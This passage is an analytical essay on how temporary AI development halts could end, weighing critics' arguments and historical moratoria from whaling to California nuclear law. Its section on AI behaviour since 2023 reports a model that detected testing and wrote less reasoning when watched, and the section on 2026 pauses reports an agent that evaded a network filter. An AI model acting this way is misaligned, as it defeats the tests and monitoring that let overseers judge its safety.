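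Deadlock occurs when one side prefers the default to any available deal. If the pause lapses by default and a rival's progress makes a lapse worth 9 to the impatient government, it refuses even loose conditions, and the pause ends with the danger unresolved. If the pause instead continues by default, and the cautious government decides that no test can be trusted and values an indefinite pause at 11, it refuses even strict conditions, and the pause becomes a de facto permanent ban.

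Finke seems to recommend a halt that lapses, since he writes that the agreement should end after five years and that the parties may agree to extend it. A two-year extension would help if they were close to a deal. Otherwise, the same two governments would face the same choice in year seven. He suggests letting a chosen subset of members approve the conditions, which could stop a small country from blocking them. But China would be unlikely to sign if the NATO countries could outvote it, and if its consent were required, it could still block the conditions.

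The withdrawal clause also affects which exit conditions the cautious government should offer. Suppose the halt continues by default, but the impatient government can leave on four months' notice and values leaving at 4, a little less than a lapse because leaving would damage its reputation. It then rejects strict conditions, which are worth only 3. If its departure would wreck the agreement, the cautious government does better to offer loose conditions, just as it would if the halt lapsed by default. The clause allows withdrawal only after extraordinary events, but a government that risks only its reputation could claim almost anything was extraordinary. Drafters who want the halt to survive a disagreement therefore have to penalize leaving, as MIRI's draft does by making a departing country give up its large chip clusters, and that makes governments warier of signing.

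If the parties deadlock, the agreement could double the cap each year until they agree, instead of letting it lapse or stay fixed. After five years the cap would be 32 times its original level, which is a large increase but far tighter than no cap. The impatient government would still gain from stalling, but much less than from a lapse, and the cautious one could no longer keep the cap fixed by refusing every proposal. The parties could settle the rate at the start, before either knew which side of the argument it would be on. They would have to set it carefully, because capability rises even under a fixed cap as methods improve.

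## The case against starting a halt that may never end

Careful drafting only helps if later governments keep to the terms. They could renew a halt that was supposed to lapse, or keep raising the standard for lifting it. Some critics think this is so likely, and would do so much harm, that governments shouldn't start a halt at all. The AI researcher Matthew Barnett made the fullest case in a 2023 essay. (A different Barnett co-wrote MIRI's call for a halt lasting "years, decades, or centuries".) He was unsure whether a brief pause would do more good than harm, but thought an indefinite one would probably do more harm. He also thought that campaigning for a pause of unspecified length made an indefinite one more likely.

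### What Barnett's estimate covers

Barnett put the chance of an indefinite pause at between 10% and 50%. He meant legal restrictions that have no fixed, predictable end date and that delay the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years compared with an unregulated market. An open-ended ban that was repealed after delaying advanced AI by 12 years would count, even though it ended.

The estimate covers every way such restrictions could come about, but someone deciding whether to start a temporary pause needs to know the chance that this particular pause would become permanent. If that chance is 10%, starting is worthwhile on average unless a permanent ban would do more than nine times as much harm as a temporary pause would do good. If the chance is 50%, starting is a mistake if the harm would exceed the good. People who think nobody can ever make superintelligence safe don't count a permanent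 ban as a harm, so this argument gives them little reason to oppose a pause.

Barnett described three routes to an indefinite pause. Governments could write one into law from the start, as many have done with human cloning. They could extend a pause meant to be temporary, as Germany did with nuclear power after the Fukushima accident. Or they could regulate so strictly that building advanced AI would be legal but practically impossible, which is roughly how he sees American nuclear energy. A sunset clause protects only against the second route. Under the third, nobody declares a halt, so there is no exit clause to invoke.

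### Why he expects extensions

Barnett thought a temporary halt would continue by default, mainly because nobody knows how to prove an AI system safe. The system might hide its intentions even from people examining it closely. Without a breakthrough in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, he doubted developers could meet a standard of proof within decades, perhaps even centuries. Overhang would make governments still more reluctant to lift the halt. People who feared for their jobs, or liked things as they were, could also take over a halt that safety campaigners had started.

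The argument from proof is much weaker against a halt that can end once the risk is low, the standard regulators apply to reactors, or one that lapses unless lawmakers renew it. But lawmakers would face the same overhang and the same worried workers at each renewal and might renew every time, though each vote would at least give opponents a chance to end the halt.

Nora Belrose, another AI researcher who argued against a pause in 2023, expected the decision to lift it to become a culture war almost unconnected to the state of safety research. She also expected that research to stagnate, because a pause would confine researchers to experiments on existing models. She pointed to the period before 2020, when safety researchers had no general-purpose systems to study and, in her view, produced very little of use. Her argument only partly supports Dean Ball's point about circularity, because researchers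 during a halt today would have far stronger systems to study than anyone had in 2019.

### From a long halt to a police state

Barnett's most serious charge is that keeping a halt going for more than a few decades would plausibly require a global police state. He reasoned as follows:

1. A country that broke the halt could become enormously rich, perhaps richer within a decade than the rest of the world combined.
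2. Governments can't even get rid of tax havens, although the reward for becoming one is much smaller.
3. A lasting halt would therefore need much stronger global coordination, probably a world government, and perhaps wars against countries that refused to join.
4. As chips and methods improved, small groups could afford to train dangerous models, so the authorities would have to watch people as well as data centres.
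5. Better methods come from small experiments and published papers, so the authorities would also have to police research and speech.

To show what this could look like, Barnett quoted a scenario by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which everyone must wear a collar of cameras and microphones that streams to monitoring stations. He said the damage could outlast the halt, citing East German voters, who still differ from West German ones decades after reunification. He didn't accuse campaigners of wanting any of this, and he called his conclusion uncertain.

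The comparison with tax havens assumes that every country gains by abandoning the halt. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, gives a counterexample in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026). In it, a country faces a 50% chance of human extinction if it builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. As long as the rival holds back, the country has good reason to hold back too, because rushing would raise its risk of extinction from 10% to 50%. But Carlsmith concedes that a government that thinks the danger is imaginary may rush whatever others do, and a few such governments could be enough to make Barnett right.

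The fourth step depends on how long the halt lasts. Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, by members of an interdisciplinary research group, proposes that factories stop making chips that can train new models and instead make chips that can only run approved ones. The group claims such a pause could last a decade or more, depending on how quickly training becomes more efficient. Someone training a small model on one computer might escape detection, but training a model well beyond today's frontier would take hundreds of thousands of chips running for months or years. Inspectors could look for operations of that size without watching everyone. If the number of chips needed halved every year, though, a model that requires 300,000 chips today would require about 300 in ten years.

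Both claims could be true, because Mint's group is discussing a halt of about a decade and Barnett one of several decades. A government that wanted to keep a halt for longer would eventually have to choose between much harsher surveillance and losing control of the technology. Carlsmith supports restraint, but he agrees that the monitoring needed to be confident of catching secret research on methods would be "extremely scary in itself". He doubts that never building superintelligence is an option, because any restraint would be too imperfect to last. If he is right, fewer halts would become permanent than Barnett feared, and more would collapse.

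### What AI systems have done since 2023

Barnett accepted that a global police state would be better than an imminent AI catastrophe. But he opposed risking a police state because he thought the arguments predicting catastrophe were abstract and had little support from the behaviour of real systems. Several of his claims about that behaviour are now easier to judge.

One argument against a halt was that AI had turned out to be good at understanding human values. Earlier writers had feared that values were too complicated to specify to a machine, but GPT-4 seemed to grasp ordinary morality about as well as a typical adult. This claim has held up, since even a model that behaved well only to pass a test would need to know what good behaviour was.

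Barnett also saw no strong reason to expect an AI's motives to change in unfamiliar situations if its other qualities carried over. Later evidence makes this harder to check. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, reports that OpenAI's Astra model recognised that it was being tested around half the time. When testers told Astra that someone was reading its written reasoning, it wrote down much less. Both findings weaken the evidence that Astra has good motives, though neither shows that it has bad ones. If a model passes 1,000 tests but recognises 500 of them as tests, only the other 500 are good evidence of how it behaves when it doesn't detect any checking, and the testers may not know which 500 those are.

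Barnett expected commercial incentives to produce AI systems more ethical than most people, since customers want patient and helpful products. According to Rodriguez, the testers told OpenAI they couldn't tell whether Astra was safe, and the company released it anyway. Competition may well reward pleasant behavior, but here it also seems to have rewarded releasing a model before anyone could say what produced that behavior. Barnett also expected every relevant country to regulate AI and monitor training without extra campaigning, which looks too optimistic so far for the United States, where the government relies on voluntary commitments.

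His claim that nobody could rule out hidden intentions has become stronger, which creates a problem for his overall case. He needs hidden intentions to be hard to rule out, so that a halt would never end, but also unlikely, so that little is lost by not starting one. Both could be true, but the Astra results that make a halt harder to lift also make it riskier to go ahead without one.

### Whether a halt or a race concentrates more power

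Belrose rejected a pause because she thought governments were unlikely to establish a global one that achieved its supporters' goals. Even if they did, she thought the global institutions needed to enforce it would create too great a risk of permanent tyranny, which she considers an existential catastrophe. An authority that could inspect every large computer and shut down any project could exempt its own, and nobody else would then have AI strong enough to resist it.

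The MIRI researchers who drafted the treaty respond that the race would concentrate power more than a halt would. The winner would control superintelligence, if anyone could, whereas an authority that only forbids training would not gain a stronger AI. This argument is persuasive while the halt lasts but less so for how it ends, because one of MIRI's suggested conditions for lifting the halt is a single, globally monitored AI project, which could also concentrate power.

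Carlsmith explains why an exit tends to centralise power. He distinguishes "red-lighting" (stopping development) from "green-lighting" (approving the next step once it is safe enough). A single country can do both without much trouble. The American aviation regulator approves planes without building any, and manufacturers can show it confidential designs without handing them to competitors.

This is much harder between rivals. An international body might need to see how an American model works before approving it, and the United States would suspect some of the evaluators of secretly working for China. The rivals could share their methods freely, but the leader would lose its advantage, and any secret project would get the methods too. They could merge their work into one project, which would concentrate power. Or they could approve nothing, and the halt would never end. Making a halt easier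 to end, as Barnett's critics would suggest, can therefore strengthen Belrose's objection.

Carlsmith hopes AI systems might be able to check safety claims without revealing the methods behind them. He also suggests spreading oversight across several independent bodies and using sunset clauses to stop any of them from becoming entrenched. But he is unsure whether restraint would reduce or increase the concentration of power overall. He also worries that democracies could lose their lead to authoritarian governments, which might then use AI to dominate everyone else permanently.

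### If nobody restarts

Barnett and Belrose feared that ending a halt would release too much progress at once, but wolajacy (2026), in the LessWrong forum post *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have*, fears that little progress would follow. The post assumes the scaling hypothesis, roughly that AI improves mainly by using more compute. On this view, progress comes from chips getting cheaper over decades and from rising investment, which has driven the recent pace. A pause would break the momentum that sustains this investment, and permission to resume would not restore it. The likely result would be an AI winter, a period when funding and interest collapse, and any further progress would depend on the slow improvement of chips. Because wolajacy considers never developing superintelligence worse than even a moderate existential risk, the post argues for going ahead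 now.

The essay's evidence that investors frighten easily is a recent crisis over Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that the market fell so far that President Trump intervened to reinstate Huang. The fall supports the essay's point, but the intervention suggests that a government that wanted AI to continue wouldn't leave the matter to investors, and that after a halt it could pay for new training runs itself.

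A halt also wouldn't end the AI industry. Customers could keep using today's models, as Rodriguez points out, so companies would still have income and a reason to run data centres. Funding for AI collapsed in the 1970s and again in the late 1980s, and recovered both times. A slow restart is plausible, but that is weak support for the claim that people will never have a better chance.

The restart argument seems to contradict the claim that an overhang makes resumption explosive, but the disagreement is largely about how much money developers could raise after a halt. Suppose a dollar buys 16 times as much computing after a ten-year halt, the rate Belrose assumed, while the largest budget anyone will fund falls from $10 billion to $500 million. The first run after the halt would use 0.8 times as much compute as the last run before it. If better methods also cut the compute needed for a given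 result to a tenth, that run would do as well as one with eight times the old compute and the old methods. If the budget had stayed at $10 billion, the equivalent would be 160 times the old compute.

A halt could produce a funding collapse and later the largest possible overhang, but not both at once. Investors might stay away for years while chips kept getting cheaper, until a small group could afford a very large jump in capabilities that nobody was still watching for.

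The remedies also conflict. Raising a compute limit slowly would soften a jump but give investors less reason to return. Mint's plan to phase out the chips that can train new models would shrink the overhang, but factories would have to start making such chips again before development could resume.

### How long is worth waiting?

A common reply to critics of a long halt is that even a tiny reduction in existential risk justifies almost any delay. About two decades before Barnett's essay, Bostrom argued that reducing the risk by one percentage point could justify waiting more than ten million years. Barnett pointed out that this assumes a civilisation with twice the resources is twice as good, that people alive today are replaceable, that future benefits count fully however distant they are, and that the wait doesn't change the kind of civilisation that follows. He found the last assumption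 especially weak, because if human values are so fragile that AI developers could easily fail to capture them, those values could also be lost during a very long halt.

Carlsmith gives future generations a lot of weight but still sees a limit to how long waiting is worthwhile. He puts the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from other causes, such as nuclear war or engineered pandemics, at about 0.1%. If safe superintelligence would remove that risk, waiting another year is worthwhile only if research during that year lowers the danger from AI by more than about 0.1 percentage points.

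In the earlier example, lifting a halt today carried a 10% risk of catastrophe, and every five years of research halved it. By Carlsmith's reasoning, the halt should end after about 19 years, when the risk has fallen to about 0.7%. He puts the ordinary death rate at 0.75% a year. If safe superintelligence would end those deaths, and the only aim were to prolong the lives of people now alive, the halt should end after about five years, with the risk still near 5%. A government that insisted on a risk of 0.01% would wait 50 years. Carlsmith criticises campaigners who ask for formal proof or near-total consensus before lifting a halt, because such standards leave out what is lost with each further year of delay.

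He thinks a large coalition could probably hold back dangerous AI for at least a few years by controlling chips. Secret progress on methods is a serious obstacle to a halt lasting decades, and may make one impossible. He would prefer a series of gates, each with its own safety standard, to a single pause that ends when someone declares the problem solved. The standards could change if unapproved projects were catching up, so a failing halt could still be replaced by something better than an unrestricted race. He accepts that a halt could eventually do more harm than good even while AI still posed a significant risk, but for now he thinks restraint is worth serious effort.

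Supporters of a pause have long worried about imperfect versions. Holden Karnofsky, then at the funder Open Philanthropy and married to Anthropic's president, wrote in *We're not ready* (2023) that advanced AI posed enormous risks, but he was unsure whether a partial pause would help. A partial pause leaves some countries, or some ways of improving AI, unrestricted. Belrose thought any realistic pause would be partial. She expected the least safety-conscious researchers to join labs in countries that hadn't paused, perhaps working remotely from home. She also expected progress in those countries to set a deadline for everyone else.

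Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, nevertheless recommends pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that the offer of a deal is serious. If the talks failed and the Chinese leadership seemed determined to race, development would resume as slowly as possible without losing to China. This pause could end without anyone proving that superintelligence is safe, which removes Barnett's main reason for expecting an extension. But talks can continue for years without clearly failing, and by then the investors might have left.

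## Whether temporary moratoria end

Governments and scientists have temporarily halted other kinds of research and industry, and only some of those halts have ended. Biologists resumed work with recombinant DNA within two years of stopping it, and American officials lifted a freeze on funding for risky virus research after three years. Swiss lawmakers have extended a five-year moratorium on genetically modified crops five times. California is still waiting for the waste-disposal technology that it made a condition for new nuclear plants in 1976. The ban on commercial whaling remains in force 36 years after its review was due. Germany's three-month nuclear moratorium led to a law closing every reactor in the country. Many governments have outlawed heritable human gene editing, which scientists had only asked one another to postpone.

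### Halts that ended once there were rules

In July 1974 a group of American biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They feared, for example, that someone might create bacteria carrying genes from tumour viruses. The halt was voluntary and had no end date. It was to last until researchers understood the hazards better or could keep the new molecules from spreading.

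About 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. They agreed that most recombinant DNA experiments could resume if laboratories matched their precautions to the estimated risk. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, issued guidelines along those lines in June 1976. Nobody had shown that the experiments were safe, and the guidelines still forbade the most worrying ones. The halt ended because there were now rules for doing the work, which the people who had asked for the halt could help write.

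The second halt concerned "gain-of-function" research, which gives a virus new abilities. In October 2014 the White House stopped new federal funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more contagious in mammals. The freeze was to last until the government had a policy for reviewing such projects. The health department adopted one in December 2017. The NIH lifted the freeze the same day, although scientists still disagreed about whether the experiments were worth the risk.

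That disagreement returned in May 2025, when President Trump ordered a new suspension of federally funded gain-of-function research that the government considers dangerous. The suspension was to last at least until his science office had written a replacement policy. The order gave the office 120 days, but the office missed the deadline. An exit condition that only requires writing rules is easy to meet, but a later government that distrusts the rules can stop the work again.

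### Whaling: the science arrived and the votes did not

The International Whaling Commission (IWC) regulates whaling under a 1946 treaty. In 1982 its members voted, 25 to 7 with 5 abstentions, to set all commercial catch limits to zero from the 1986 season. The clause, paragraph 10(e), appears in the IWC's *Amendments to the Schedule of the International Convention*. It required the IWC to keep the zero limits under review on the best scientific advice and, "by 1990 at the latest", to assess their effect on whale stocks. The full wording, which the California Coastal Commission (2010) reproduces, adds that the IWC would then "consider modification of this provision". The clause therefore set a deadline for considering a change but did not require one. The limits stay at zero unless three-quarters of those voting agree to raise them.

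The International Whaling Commission's *The 'moratorium'* gives two of the reasons for the 1982 decision. Scientists lacked the data to set safe limits with the method then in use, and members disagreed about whether whaling was acceptable at all. Research could help only with the lack of data.

The International Whaling Commission's Scientific Committee spent more than eight years developing a way to calculate safe catches for plentiful stocks despite poor data. According to the commission's *Resolution 1994-5* (1994), members accepted the method at their 44th annual meeting, in 1992, but noted that further steps were needed before anyone could use it. The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that 16 of the 28 countries present voted to set up a monitoring scheme first. Eleven abstained, and only Norway voted against, because it wanted the moratorium to end immediately. Norway announced that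 it would resume hunting the next year, which it could do lawfully because it had formally objected to the 1982 decision. Iceland had just left the commission.

The members then negotiated the monitoring scheme from 1994 to 2006. They argued about how many international observers to have, how to track ships, whether to keep a DNA register of every whale killed, who would pay, and how to limit the animals' suffering. Most of these demands were reasonable, since the Soviet Union had concealed enormous catches under the earlier limits. But opponents of whaling could find something in the list to object to at every meeting. In 2004 the chair proposed a package that would have ended the moratorium on a set day and limited commercial whaling to countries' own waters for perhaps the first five years. Some governments rejected any link between agreeing on a scheme and lifting the moratorium.

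Japan forced a vote in 2005 and lost by 23 to 29, with 5 abstentions. It needed a three-quarters majority, or 39 of the 52 votes counted, so 14 votes against would have been enough to block it. A year later the working group reported an impasse. The International Whaling Commission (2010) then considered a ten-year interim arrangement during which members would try to settle their differences, but members couldn't agree on that either.

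*The IWC moratorium on commercial whaling was not a value judgment* blames the failure of those talks largely on campaigners who described a temporary measure as a permanent ban. It is right about the text, which plainly allows for other catch limits, but opponents could keep the moratorium going without misreading the text, just by continuing to vote no. Paragraph 10(e) doesn't restrict their reasons for doing so. According to Defra's *80th anniversary of International Whaling Commission*, for instance, the British government objects to commercial whaling as "unnecessarily cruel", an objection that doesn't depend on how many whales there are.

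Japan left the commission in 2019 and hunts whales commercially outside it. At the commission's meeting in Australia this autumn, Antigua and Barbuda proposed a resolution aimed at reviving commercial whaling but withdrew it on the last day, according to Kessler (2026), in *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling*. OceanCare's *NGOs appellieren an Tropenparadies Antigua und Barbuda* reports that the country had also tried at the two previous meetings. The high voting threshold also hinders opponents of whaling. Rhein-Zeitung's *«Bittere Bilanz» in Hobart* reports that a proposed whale sanctuary in the South Atlantic fell four votes short of the required three-quarters at the same meeting.

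The whaling industry, which wanted the moratorium lifted, has shrunk. Only Norway, Iceland and Japan still hunt whales commercially. Iceland cancelled its hunts in 2024 and 2025, partly because demand was weak, but sent a ship out again this June. *Iceland resumes whale hunt despite growing protest* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026) gives a recommended limit of 150 fin whales. Iceland's government plans a bill next spring that could end the hunt permanently.

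### California: a good procedure with nothing to certify

California's 1976 law has much better exit terms than the whaling clause. Under *Section 25524.2* of the California Public Resources Code (2019), the state's Energy Commission may approve new nuclear plants once it finds that a technology for permanently disposing of high-level waste exists, has been demonstrated and has been approved by the responsible federal agency. (A companion section sets a similar condition for reprocessing spent fuel.) The commission must report its finding to the legislature, and either house then has 100 legislative days to reject it by majority vote. If the commission reconsiders and reaches the same finding, only a new statute passed by both houses can block it.

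The law specifies who decides whether the condition has been met, sets a timetable, and makes a second veto harder than the first. It requires only a demonstrated disposal method, not a working site. The California Energy Commission's *Nuclear Power Reactors in California* (2020) describes a stricter condition, with the moratorium lasting until the federal government "implements a solution".

In January 1978 the commission told the legislature that it could not yet make the findings. Three utilities asked it to reconsider. It refused, but it was optimistic. *California Energy Commission Order Denying Petition Relating to Nuclear Reprocessing*, which Ryan (1978) passed on to federal regulators, called the January decision advisory and said the commission expected significant developments soon. It listed the federal standards and studies to watch for, many of them due by 1979. That year the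 commission also turned down Sundesert, a proposed plant with two large reactors on which the backers had already spent $100 million (Los Angeles Times, 1986).

Nearly half a century later, the commission has still not made the finding. The California Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications' *AB 2647* (2026) attributes this to the lack of a permanent repository for spent fuel from commercial reactors. Federal law required the national government to start accepting the fuel by 1998, and Congress chose a site at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, but legal challenges, technical problems, licensing delays and rising costs held the project up. Pacific Gas & Electric, the state's largest utility, challenged the moratorium, but the Supreme Court upheld it in 1983. The justices accepted that a state could refuse nuclear plants on economic grounds, since nobody could estimate the cost of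 waste disposal before the federal government had settled on a method.

California's legislators could repeal the condition themselves, and some have tried. The California Assembly Committee on Natural Resources' *AB 1757* (2026) lists six earlier bills to repeal or loosen the moratorium, from 2007 to 2025, all of which failed in that committee. In April the committee stopped a seventh, which would have exempted reactors of 20 megawatts or less. Another bill originally exempted "advanced" reactors, but its sponsor reduced it to a request for a study. That version passed almost unanimously, and the governor signed it on 30 September. GovBuddy's *AB 2647* (2026) gives the final text, which requires the Energy Commission to report by January 2028 on what nuclear power could contribute and to recommend changes to the moratorium.

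According to the sponsor, state agencies had left new nuclear plants out of their 2021 models of a clean electricity system because the moratorium made such plants illegal. The moratorium had therefore discouraged research into whether it was still worth having. A halt on AI could likewise discourage research into what advanced systems might be good for, in addition to any effect on safety research.

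Defenders of the moratorium think it is working. *Happy Birthday, Nuclear Safeguards Act* (Christie, 2026), written for the Sierra Club, an environmental group, fairly criticizes the exemption bills for barely addressing waste, which was the reason for the law. But it also argues that small reactors would produce expensive power, that wind and solar make them unnecessary, and that federal safety regulation is getting worse. Those other objections would remain even if a waste repository opened.

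It's also unclear how much the moratorium has prevented. The Natural Resources committee notes that nuclear power didn't flourish in the many states without legal limits, mainly because it was costly and financially risky. Ralph Cavanagh, who helped negotiate an agreement to close California's last nuclear plant, told Insurance Journal (2026) that no utility in the state had shown "the slightest interest" in building another. That may be too strong, since Southern California Edison supported the study bill. Still, a halt on something few companies want to build can last a long time with little opposition, and we shouldn't expect that with AI.

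### How other states got out

The US Department of Energy's *What Is a Nuclear Moratorium?* (2024) lists California among 16 American states that restricted nuclear plants from the 1970s onwards. Many were waiting for the same federal repository. Wisconsin was the first to repeal its restrictions, in 2016. Kentucky, Montana, West Virginia and Illinois followed, and New Jersey joined them this year. According to World Nuclear News' *Three US states pave way for new nuclear*, New Jersey law had required a method of waste disposal approved by federal regulators, a standard that the state said "cannot be met". The new law instead accepts safe storage that complies with federal rules.

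The repository still doesn't exist, so none of these states waited for the federal government to solve the disposal problem. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026), which favours nuclear power, attributes the recent repeals to rising demand for electricity, the need to cut carbon emissions and hopes of economic development.

Six repeals among 16 states in ten years is a little under 5% per state per year. Over the previous four decades the rate was zero. It would have been badly wrong here to assume a constant yearly chance of ending, though that assumption is convenient for calculating how long an AI halt might last. The states' restrictions lasted until outside circumstances changed, and then several states repealed theirs within a few years of each other.

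### End dates that nobody let arrive

Swiss voters approved a five-year moratorium on growing genetically modified crops commercially in November 2005. It was due to lapse in 2010, but the government proposed an extension so that a national research programme on the risks and benefits could finish, and parliament agreed. The programme reported in 2012 that it had found no harm to health or the environment specific to genetic modification. Parliament extended the moratorium again anyway, and then again in 2017, 2021 and 2025. It now runs to the end of 2030.

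Switzerland's moratorium on genetically modified crops shows that a sunset clause doesn't guarantee that a temporary measure will end. The clause made elected representatives decide openly every few years whether to renew the moratorium. There was usually a comfortable majority for renewal because many consumers didn't want the crops and the main farmers' association supported the moratorium. Lawmakers deliberately chose it five times, though they never had to say they were choosing something permanent.

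Germany's moratorium was shorter and ended in a stricter law. On 14 March 2011, three days after the Fukushima nuclear disaster began in Japan, Chancellor Angela Merkel announced a planned three-month suspension of a recent decision to let German reactors run for longer. The seven oldest reactors had to shut down while experts reviewed safety. The review found German plants better protected than Fukushima against flooding and power loss. Parliament nevertheless voted on 30 June to close every German reactor by the end of 2022, and the last three shut in April 2023 after a short extension.

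Germany's temporary nuclear moratorium did become permanent, as people often point out, but an earlier government had already passed a law in 2002 to phase out nuclear power. Merkel's coalition had loosened that law's timetable only in the autumn of 2010, so the moratorium gave a country long divided over nuclear power an occasion to return to its previous policy. A halt is probably more likely to become permanent where a large movement already wants the technology gone, and such movements have formed quickly against AI.

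Human germline editing, which changes genes that a child will pass on, is the closest parallel to the Statement on Superintelligence. In December 2015, the organisers of an international summit said it would be irresponsible to use the technique to create children until the safety issues had been resolved and there was broad agreement in society that the use was appropriate. The Statement set much the same two conditions ten years later. Neither condition for germline editing has been met.

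In 2018 a Chinese scientist, He Jiankui, announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls. China imprisoned him, and in 2021 it made the practice a crime. Dozens of other countries also prohibit it. The American restriction is technically temporary. Since December 2015, Congress has attached a clause to its annual spending laws that stops the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications to edit embryos for pregnancy. The clause expires with each spending law, but Congress has kept renewing it.

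### The AI pauses of 2026

The pauses in AI this year were much shorter, and the companies imposed most of them on themselves. OpenAI held back its biggest training run for a few weeks in August after finding that its Astra model was extremely good at hacking. Rodriguez reports that the company used the time to tighten security and run more safety tests. OpenAI's account, *Path to Astra* (September 2026), dates the restart to 28 August. OpenAI itself judged when the work was finished, and it later released Astra despite the testers' doubts. Rodriguez thinks competition makes this hard to avoid, because rivals can win customers, investors and researchers each week a company holds back.

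In September OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models. The Press Trust of India reported that month that an agent had got past a network filter during a training run, while the Associated Press connected the pause to agents that had probed American government websites. OpenAI said it would resume when it was confident it had additional safeguards in place. This is a kind of exit condition, but the company set no date, and nobody outside it had a say in whether the safeguards were good enough.

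Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had paused some of its riskier training environments for several weeks. It too decided for itself when the pause could end.

The American government imposed the fourth pause in June, when it used export controls to suspend access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Two weeks before the suspension ended, Shapira complained in *Why I'm Happy the US Government BANNED Claude Fable* that officials kept changing their explanation. Officials said a source had told them that a way around the model's safeguards was dangerous, while Anthropic said the workaround was nothing special. Shapira still welcomed the suspension because it showed that a government could pause AI if it wanted to. The suspension's end showed that a government could also lift a pause. The details fit the repair and staged reopening described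 in *The Law of Stop*, which were complete by 1 July.

These episodes provide little evidence about a long halt. Three were voluntary, and the fourth covered one product and did not restrict training. If anything, they suggest that a short AI pause is more likely to end too early than too late, at least while the people who want to resume also decide whether it's safe to do so.

### What goes with an ending

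The table sets the cases side by side. The fourth column gives the default rule.

| Halt | What it waited for | Who decided | Default | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Knowledge of the hazards, or ways to contain them | Scientists, then the NIH | Continue | Work resumed under rules by 1976 |
| Gain-of-function funding, 2014 | A federal review policy | US government | Continue | Lifted in 2017; new suspension ordered in 2025 |
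| Swiss modified crops, 2005 | A date | Parliament | Lapse | Extended five times, now to 2030 |
| Nuclear plants in California, 1976 | Approved waste disposal | State Energy Commission, subject to veto | Continue | Still in force |
| Nuclear plants in New Jersey | Approved waste disposal | State officials | Continue | Legislators replaced the condition in 2026 |
| Commercial whaling, 1982 | A scientific review by 1990 | Three-quarters of members voting | Continue | Still in force; three countries hunt |
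| German reactors, 2011 | A date and a safety review | Government, then parliament | Lapse | Became a phase-out law within four months |
| US review of germline editing, 2015 | A date, every year | Congress | Lapse | Renewed repeatedly |
| OpenAI's largest run, August 2026 | Better security and more tests | OpenAI | Continue | Restarted on 28 August |
| OpenAI's top models, September 2026 | Additional safeguards | OpenAI | Continue | OpenAI gave no end date |
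| Some Anthropic training, 2026 | Better alignment and security | Anthropic | Continue | Paused for several weeks |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | A fix for a safeguard failure | US government | Continue | Access restored by 1 July |

No halt in this table ended by expiring automatically. Switzerland, Germany and the United States Congress all had temporary measures that would have expired by themselves, but lawmakers renewed or replaced every one. Both of the older halts that officials or scientists lifted would have continued by default. But defaults matter mainly in a deadlock, and the Swiss and German parliaments weren't deadlocked, because majorities wanted the restrictions to stay. The default mattered most for whaling. If the zero catch limits had needed a new three-quarters vote every ten years, they would probably have lapsed by now.

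Naming a judge seems to help only when that judge, or someone it can influence, can meet the exit condition. The NIH could write laboratory guidelines, and the health department a review policy. California's Energy Commission had clearer instructions than either, but it couldn't build a federal repository. The whaling commission's scientists finished their work, but the decision then passed to governments that disagreed about something else.

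A third possible reason that moratoria end is that the industry wants to resume. The biologists of the 1970s wanted to return to their experiments, had the respect of the people writing the rules, and were soon allowed to. Whaling countries wanted to resume just as much but never had the votes, so they objected to the moratorium or left the International Whaling Commission. US states began to repeal their nuclear moratoria once electricity customers and politicians wanted new plants. Wanting to resume is evidently not enough without influence over the decision, and companies can lose interest if a halt lasts long enough for them to find other business.

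A fourth pattern, which may matter more for AI than the others, is that none of the older halts ended because somebody had solved the problem that started it. The halts on recombinant DNA and gain-of-function research ended with rules for managing the danger, and New Jersey's ended because legislators accepted an easier condition. Only the suspension of Claude Fable 5 seems to have ended with a repair, which fixed one specific fault.

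The pause in the Sanders and Casar bill, which would last until a federal review process is working, resembles the halts that ended. A halt that lasts until scientists agree that superintelligence is safe resembles California's wait for a repository, or the wait for consensus on germline editing. Judging by these cases, such a halt would most likely end because a later government accepted a weaker standard. Supporters of a halt should find that at least as worrying as a permanent halt, since a government under economic pressure might accept a standard much weaker than the one the public had voted for.

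### How far so few cases can be trusted

Of the seven moratoria named at the start, two ended as planned. If the seven were a random sample of all temporary halts, the 95% confidence interval for the share that end as planned would run from about 4% to 71%. But they are far from a random sample, because people remember the moratoria that lasted for decades or became famous successes. Few remember that the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, stopped some recombinant DNA work at Harvard and MIT in July 1976 and let it resume early the next year, after a panel of residents had studied the risks. Hundreds of similar short local halts may have ended without appearing on any list of moratoria.

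The result also depends on what is counted. Treating the 2025 suspension as a continuation of the gain-of-function freeze would leave only one clear ending in seven cases. Counting each American state's nuclear restrictions separately would add six endings, but these share a cause, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than six. The nuclear test moratorium of 1958 also ended, but only because the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961, which would be an undesirable way for an AI halt to end.

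Halts still in force are also hard to classify, because nobody knows yet whether they will end. Someone who studied state nuclear moratoria in 2015 would have found no repeals in about 40 years and might have concluded that such laws are permanent. Since then, more than a third of those states have repealed or relaxed theirs. California may do the same after its report in 2028.

AI also differs from these cases in what is at stake. Societies tend to accept long halts on things they can do without, and whale meat, modified maize and new reactors all had substitutes. Leading AI companies already earn tens of billions of dollars a year, and several governments regard the technology as essential to their security. A halt on AI is therefore less likely to survive through indifference, as California's partly has. But with so much at stake, a halt could begin only if many people were badly frightened,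 and they might then be slow to let it end.

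## Whether public and political support lasts for decades

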